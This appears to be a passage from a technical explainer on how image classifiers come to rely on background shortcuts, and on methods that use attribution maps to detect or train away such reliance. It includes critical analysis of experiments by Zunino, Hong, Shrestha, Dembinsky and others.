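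Tracing the training data requires access to it, and gradient maps of training pictures may also highlight whatever stands out, such as a red square. A useful check is to add the red square to the picture of the misclassified sheep. If the label changes from "cow" to "sheep", the missing square explains the mistake.

### Shortcuts of different strengths

Real shortcuts are often weaker than planted ones, since few domain cues appear in nearly every picture of a class. Experiments that strengthen a cue in steps can show how strong it must be before a test detects it.

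In a second experiment, Bacha and George put a coloured patch on a fraction of the dogs in a training set of dogs, ships and cars. They trained a new network for each of 17 fractions from 0% to 100%. As the fraction rose, the networks misclassified more ships with the patch as dogs. Accuracy on dogs without the patch stayed fairly high until almost every training dog had one. A transplant test would therefore have detected this shortcut at a much lower fraction than a removal test.

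Bacha and George also found that a growing share of the brightest pixels in their training maps fell inside the patch. This is consistent with the model relying increasingly on the patch, but some of the increase may be because more of the influential training pictures had a patch.

In October 2026, Tokas and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a coloured block in a fixed position and a different colour for each class. They added it to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures in steps of 10 points, and trained a classifier at each of the 11 rates. They measured reliance by the accuracy gap

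Δ(s) = accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy on pictures with blocks at rate s

If a classifier is right on 70% of clean pictures and 95% of pictures with blocks, the gap is −25 points. As the gap becomes more negative, a good method should assign less importance to real concepts, such as glasses or blond hair.

Their own method, Hide and Seek, hides a concept and measures the change in the class probability. The average importance it gave to real concepts correlated with the gap at 0.85 on CelebA, a dataset of faces, and at 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. For TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42. Three versions of another method, which fits a simpler model to the classifier's outputs, were also inconsistent across the two datasets.

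This supports measuring the change in output directly, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers averaged the importance of real concepts and did not measure the block's importance. A classifier can become less sensitive to glasses without becoming more sensitive to the block. Covering the block at each rate would test the shortcut itself. The method can't test cues without a location, such as lighting, because there is no region to hide.

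### What to report about a domain cue

The ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) covers the model and output, the features and display, the reference picture, the meaning of a missing feature, the path or sampling method, the method's mathematical guarantees, approximation error, randomisation tests, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses.

The paper's worked example applies Integrated Gradients to a ResNet-50, using a blurred reference and 200 steps. It gives an insertion area of 0.74 and an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. These figures help a reader judge the maps as a whole, but they don't show whether a particular cue affects the decision.

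A report on domain cues also needs to state the layer, how the pictures were chosen and the intervention, which the checklist doesn't list as separate items. The table adapts the checklist to an invented study of whether a classifier uses streets to recognise skateboards.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and output | Architecture, training data and the score explained | ResNet-50 trained on street photographs; "skateboard" logit |
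| Layer | Where the backward pass stops, and the size of the grid | Third group of blocks, 14 by 14 positions |
| Rule | Map method, settings and program | Excitation Backprop, plain and contrastive, in Facebook's code |
| Display | Treatment of signs, and colour scale | Negative differences kept; same scale for all pictures |
| Baseline | Any reference picture for the map, and the fill for removals | No reference picture; blurred street and studio floor as fills |
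| Sample | Number of pictures and how the researcher chose them | 200 held-out street photographs, chosen at random |
| Controls | Comparison areas, and checks on the maps | Equal area of buildings; maps for three random classes |
| Intervention | Effect compared with the control, its uncertainty, and changed labels | Score fell by 1.7 more than with the control; 34 labels changed, compared with 9 |
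| Weaknesses | Other explanations that remain | Blur keeps the road's colour; another cue may replace the street |

If the effect in this example has a standard deviation of 2.4 across pictures, its standard error is 2.4/√200 = 0.17, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.0. The report should also list the cues that had no clear effect, since testing many cues makes a chance finding more likely.

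## Training a classifier to rely on the object

If tests show that a classifier relies on the background, researchers can retrain it to rely more on the object. Zunino and colleagues did this using attention maps and hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They hoped the retrained classifier would work better in new domains, where the familiar backgrounds may be missing.

### How the training works

The method changes one epoch in five, where an epoch is one pass through all the training pictures. The other four epochs use ordinary training. In every fifth epoch, the program does the following for each picture:

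1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the true class at the last block of layers.
2. Find the map's highest point.
3. If that point is on the object, keep the block's activations wherever the map is positive and set the rest to zero.
4. If it is anywhere else, keep only the activations inside the human-drawn outline.
5. Compute the loss from the remaining activations and update the weights.

Apart from the bias, ResNet-50's score for "skateboard" is the average of that class's values over all positions in the last block. The table shows the effect in an invented example with two pictures of four positions each.

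| Picture | Board | Rider | Road | Sky | Score | Positions kept | Score after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | Board, rider, road | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 2 | Board | 1 |

In picture B the road is the strongest evidence, so the program keeps only the board. This halves the score and raises the loss, so training strengthens the link between the board's features and the class. Picture A contains nearly the same evidence, but its highest point is on the board, so the program keeps the road too. Masking makes picture A easier to classify, because it removes only the sky, which counted against "skateboard". The program therefore uses the outline only when a background cue is the strongest evidence in the picture, and training doesn't correct a cue that always comes second.

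The outline doesn't remove all information about the background either. Each position in the last block has a large receptive field, so the activations over the board also depend on the road around it.

### Accuracy on six unseen domains

Zunino and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on about 25,000 COCO photographs from ten classes, including cars, horses, knives and skateboards. Training lasted 50 epochs, ten of which used masks. They then tested the model, without further training, on Syn2Real's rendered pictures and on five styles from the DomainNet collection (clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches). They compared it with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, averaging each model's results over the last four epochs of three runs.

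The guided network classified 62.04% of COCO's validation photographs correctly and the ordinary one 61.87%, so guidance did not reduce accuracy in the source domain. The guided network did better in all six new domains, with an average relative gain of 2.56%. Its average accuracy there was 51.3%, so the gain was roughly 1.3 percentage points. The results were similar when the networks were trained on about 11,000 PASCAL VOC pictures. The method also helped when combined with random changes to colour, contrast and sharpness, a common way to prepare a network for new domains.

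The researchers also varied the block at which they applied the masks and how often they did so. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with an average for each setting.

| Domain | Block 1, every 5th epoch | Block 2, every 5th | Block 3, every 5th | Block 4, every 5th | Block 4, every 10th | Block 4, every 15th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered | 58.67 | 58.02 | 57.09 | 58.56 | 58.06 | 58.08 |
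| Clip art | 63.90 | 63.21 | 62.55 | 62.59 | 61.69 | 62.22 |
| Infographics | 32.74 | 32.68 | 32.91 | 35.16 | 33.91 | 34.07 |
| Paintings | 85.30 | 85.31 | 85.10 | 84.98 | 84.86 | 84.96 |
| Quick drawings | 14.29 | 13.85 | 13.13 | 14.49 | 13.96 | 14.13 |
| Sketches | 51.74 | 51.40 | 51.32 | 51.76 | 51.04 | 51.42 |
| Average | 51.1 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 50.8 |

The averages differ by up to 0.9 points, which is most of the 1.3-point gain. The last block beats the first only because of infographics, and without that domain the first block would be 0.3 points ahead. More guidance didn't reliably help, since masking every fifteenth epoch beat masking every tenth in all six domains. The researchers say they chose the last block because it performed best. If they judged this by the accuracies in the table, they used the test domains to choose the block, which slightly inflates the reported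 gain.

Accuracy varies far more between domains than between settings, from about 85% on paintings to 14% on quick drawings. Quick drawings are rough line drawings with little or no background, so the main obstacle is probably that the objects look so different from photographs, which masking the background doesn't change.

### What people thought of the maps

On COCO's validation pictures, the guided network did better in the pointing game, meaning that its maps had their highest point on the object more often. Bargal and Zunino reported a 25% increase. To test whether people also preferred these maps, Zunino and colleagues recruited 190 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw a picture with one map from each network, in random order, and chose the map that better explained the presence of the object.

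The study covered 1,321 pictures with ten votes each. The guided network's map won on 887 pictures (67%) and the ordinary network's on 209, with 225 ties. Excluding ties, the guided network's map won on 81% of pictures.

However, the researchers had selected these 1,321 pictures because the guided network localised the object better on them. The votes show that people often agree with the pointing game, but not how often they would prefer the guided network's maps on a random sample, which would include pictures where its maps had become worse. The workers also couldn't judge faithfulness, because they saw only the maps and not how either network responded to changes in the picture.

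### Did the change in evidence cause the gain?

The better pointing-game results are weak support for the method, because it trains the network to do almost exactly what the pointing game measures. The gain in unseen domains is more interesting, but it has at least three possible explanations. The network may rely less on backgrounds, as the researchers argue. The outlines may help even if training doesn't use the maps. Or occasionally masking part of a layer may prevent overfitting, regardless of which part is masked.

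Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested the third explanation on a related task, answering questions about pictures. They studied two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a network to be more sensitive to regions people consider important. On a test set where the common answers differ from those in training, HINT raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Accuracy rose almost as much when the importance scores were reversed, so that the network became more sensitive to irrelevant regions (48.0%), and when the regions were random (48.1%). SCR gave similar results.

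Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked by making the networks rely less on which answers were common in training. Penalising every answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the data gave 48.9% accuracy. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT, but Zunino and colleagues saw no drop on COCO, so the same mechanism may not explain their gain. They could have tested this by training with random or misplaced masks, but they didn't.

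Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, compared penalising a network's gradient maps with training it on masked pictures. They pasted clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that correlated with the label, or a colour cast over the whole picture. Some networks learned from extra pictures that showed only the object. Others received a penalty when their gradient maps fell outside the object or didn't match its outline.

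The penalties mainly improved the maps. They raised the share of the map on the object by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Object-only pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These figures are best cases, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy under the same shift. Object-only pictures helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the object, and no method helped noticeably when the training data had no shortcut.

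Zunino and colleagues' outline step is closer to training on object-only pictures than to penalising maps, since it makes the network classify from the object's part of the grid. This suggests that the outlines may do most of the work, and that consulting the maps first may add little. Three further versions of the training would help to separate the explanations:

- Apply the outlines in every fifth epoch to all pictures, without computing maps. If this works as well, the maps are unnecessary.
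- Use outlines from other pictures, which have realistic shapes and sizes but are in the wrong place. If this works as well, the gain doesn't come from attending to the object.
- Keep the activations where the map is positive for every picture and never use an outline. This measures what the maps contribute alone.

Even if the correct outlines win, it remains to show that the network's evidence changed. Dembinsky and colleagues measure this without maps, by testing the network on pictures with only the object and pictures with only the shortcut. Their measure is

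Φ = accuracy on object-only pictures − accuracy on shortcut-only pictures

If guidance moves these accuracies from 60% and 50% to 70% and 35%, Φ rises from 10 to 35 points. For photographs, one could change the background and measure how much the class scores change. The strongest evidence would be that Φ rises only when the outlines are correctly placed, and that the gain in the new domain comes mostly from pictures the ordinary network had misclassified because of their backgrounds.

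### Learning the mask as well

Drawing outlines takes a lot of work, but a project may not need many. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) found that annotating 10% of the training pictures gave similar gains to annotating all of them. ALIGN, the method in *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), needs no outlines. It trains a second, smaller network, the masker, to produce a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.

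The masker looks for a region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the true class, and without which the classifier fails. If f is the classifier's probability for the true class, the main part of its loss is

(f(x ⊙ M) − f(x ⊙ (1 − M)) − 1)²

For example, if the probability is 0.9 with only the masked-in region visible and 0.3 with only the rest, the difference is 0.6 and the loss is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Two more terms favour small, smooth masks. The classifier's loss adds to the usual one a penalty for differences between its Grad-CAM map and the mask. The classifier also trains on blends of two pictures of the same class, and the map for each blend should match the two pictures' maps blended in the same proportions. The classifier trains alone for 200 steps, and then the two networks take turns for another 100.

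These losses don't distinguish an object from its background. Suppose a mask has room for either the board or the road, and the classifier gives "skateboard" a probability of 0.6 from the board alone and 0.8 from the road alone. Choosing the road gives a difference of 0.2 and choosing the board gives −0.2, so the masker learns to select the road. Training then penalizes the classifier unless its map also highlights the road. ALIGN could therefore reinforce a shortcut the classifier has already learned, whereas a human outline of the board would discourage it.

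Hong and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and two benchmarks with four domains each. VLCS combines four photo collections with five shared classes, and Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals from cameras at four locations. They trained on one domain and tested on each of the others, which gives 12 pairs of training and test domains per benchmark. SGT, SGDrop and DRE are earlier methods that also use maps in training. The table shows each method's average accuracy in per cent and the number of pairs on which it came first.

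| Method | VLCS, average | VLCS, first | Terra Incognita, average | Terra Incognita, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.6 | 0 | 31.1 | 2 |
| SGT | 63.4 | 1 | 33.7 | 3 |
| SGDrop | 60.5 | 0 | 34.5 | 3 |
| DRE | 64.2 | 3 | 32.7 | 3 |
| ALIGN | 65.9 | 8 | 31.8 | 1 |

ALIGN was the best method on VLCS but fourth of five on Terra Incognita. Its average gains over ordinary training, 1.3 and 0.7 points, are no larger than the gain from human outlines on the COCO network, though the benchmarks are too different to compare directly. Results varied much more between individual pairs of training and test collections. In VLCS, ALIGN raised accuracy on Caltech101 from 90.0% to 96.6% when the network was trained on LabelMe, but lowered it from 73.4% to 65.8% when the network was trained on SUN09.

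The comparison with DRE is the most informative because the two methods probably differ only in ALIGN's mask penalty. ALIGN follows DRE in training on blended pictures, and its reported results without the penalty are identical to DRE's. If the penalty is the only difference, matching the map to the mask raised the score by 1.7 points on VLCS and lowered it by 0.9 on Terra Incognita.

The researchers also replaced the learned mask with others, including masks from SAM, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, and masks made from the brightness of each pixel. They tested these within each domain. On the PASCAL VOC part of VLCS, the brightness masks gave an accuracy of 86.90%, against 86.91% for ALIGN and 85.51% for SAM. On the other three parts, the brightness masks also beat SAM's but trailed ALIGN by 0.1 to 2.4 points. As with the random regions for question answering, a better result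 alone does not show that a mask marks the right evidence.

### When ignoring the background lowers error

Hong and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for ignoring the background. Take a picture from the source domain, x_S, and a counterpart from the target domain, x_T, with the same object and label y but a different background. Let the label and the classifier's output f lie between −1 and 1. The squared error then changes by

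(f(x_T) − y)² − (f(x_S) − y)² = (f(x_T) − f(x_S)) (f(x_T) + f(x_S) − 2y)

The absolute value of the last bracket is at most 4, so the average error can change by at most four times the average absolute difference between f(x_T) and f(x_S). If the classifier ignores the background, its two outputs are equal and its error stays the same.

The paper states a stronger but incorrect bound, which uses the difference between the two domains' average outputs instead of the average difference within pairs. Suppose the label y is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and misleading backgrounds change the output from 0 in the source to −y in the target. The average output is 0 in both domains, so the paper's bound allows no change in error, but the squared error rises from 1 to 4. The version with pairs avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion about backgrounds.

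But the conclusion only covers how much the error changes between domains. A classifier that is wrong on 40% of pictures in both domains has a stable error, but it is worse in both than a classifier that uses the background and is wrong on 10% in the source and 30% in the target. The argument also assumes that the object looks the same in both domains, which is not true of photographs and sketches.

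### When context is legitimate evidence

Hong and colleagues also prove that the best possible classifier does worse in the source domain if it loses a feature that carries extra information about the label. They use this to argue that masks shouldn't cut off parts of the object, but the proof applies equally to the background. If water helps to identify a distant boat, a classifier that can't use the water will make more mistakes on similar photographs.

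How a classifier that relies on the background performs in a new domain, compared with one that uses only the object, depends on how well the background predicts the class there. Suppose there are two classes, and in the source domain the object alone identifies the right one in 80% of pictures and the background does so independently in 90%. The best rule there is to follow the background whenever the two disagree, which is right 90% of the time. In a new domain, this rule is right as often as the background is. If that falls to 85%, the rule is still more accurate than using only the object, but if it falls to 50%, using only the object is better by 30 points. If the object alone were right in 95% of source pictures, the best rule would always follow the object, and there would be no shortcut to correct.

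HINT improved accuracy where the common answers had changed, but Shrestha and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on a standard test where those answers had stayed the same. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that gains under a shift often came with losses on pictures where the shortcut still worked. Zunino and colleagues mask only occasionally, partly because they expect that constant masking would make the network lose context completely and hurt performance on both the source and target domains. They don't report results for masking in every epoch.

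It therefore helps to ask why a cue appears with a class. A photographer's caption appears with horses only because of how someone collected the pictures, so the link will probably break in a new collection, and suppressing the caption does little harm. The link between boats and water holds in most photo collections, as does the link between skis and ski poles, which can help a detector find skis partly buried in snow. Suppressing such cues makes sense if the classifier will have to recognise boats in a showroom or skis in a shop, but it removes useful evidence if the classifier will only see lakes and ski slopes.

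Whether guidance helps also depends on the label. For "beach" or "kitchen", the classifier should recognise the surroundings, and for some diseases the evidence may lie outside the region a person would outline. A sensible test compares the ordinary and guided classifiers on a small labelled sample from the new domain, measuring accuracy separately for pictures with typical and unusual backgrounds. Guidance is worth using if the gain on unusual backgrounds outweighs any loss on typical ones, given how common each will be.

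### Other ways to use maps to improve a model

Two other methods use Excitation Backprop without human outlines. Excitation Dropout (Zunino, Bargal and colleagues, 2018) switches off the neurons with the highest marginal winning probabilities during training, so that the network has to use other evidence. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.1% with random dropout to 81.9%, but choosing neurons by activation alone, without a top-down pass, gave 81.3%. Guided Zoom (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) is applied after training. It crops the strongest evidence for each of the top five classes, and a second network checks whether it resembles the evidence behind correct decisions in training. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.4% on bird species and from 86.9% to 88.5% on dog breeds, and Bargal and colleagues report that random crops gave no such gain. Guided Zoom may still favor a prediction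 based on a shortcut, because a background that led to correct decisions in training would count as good evidence.
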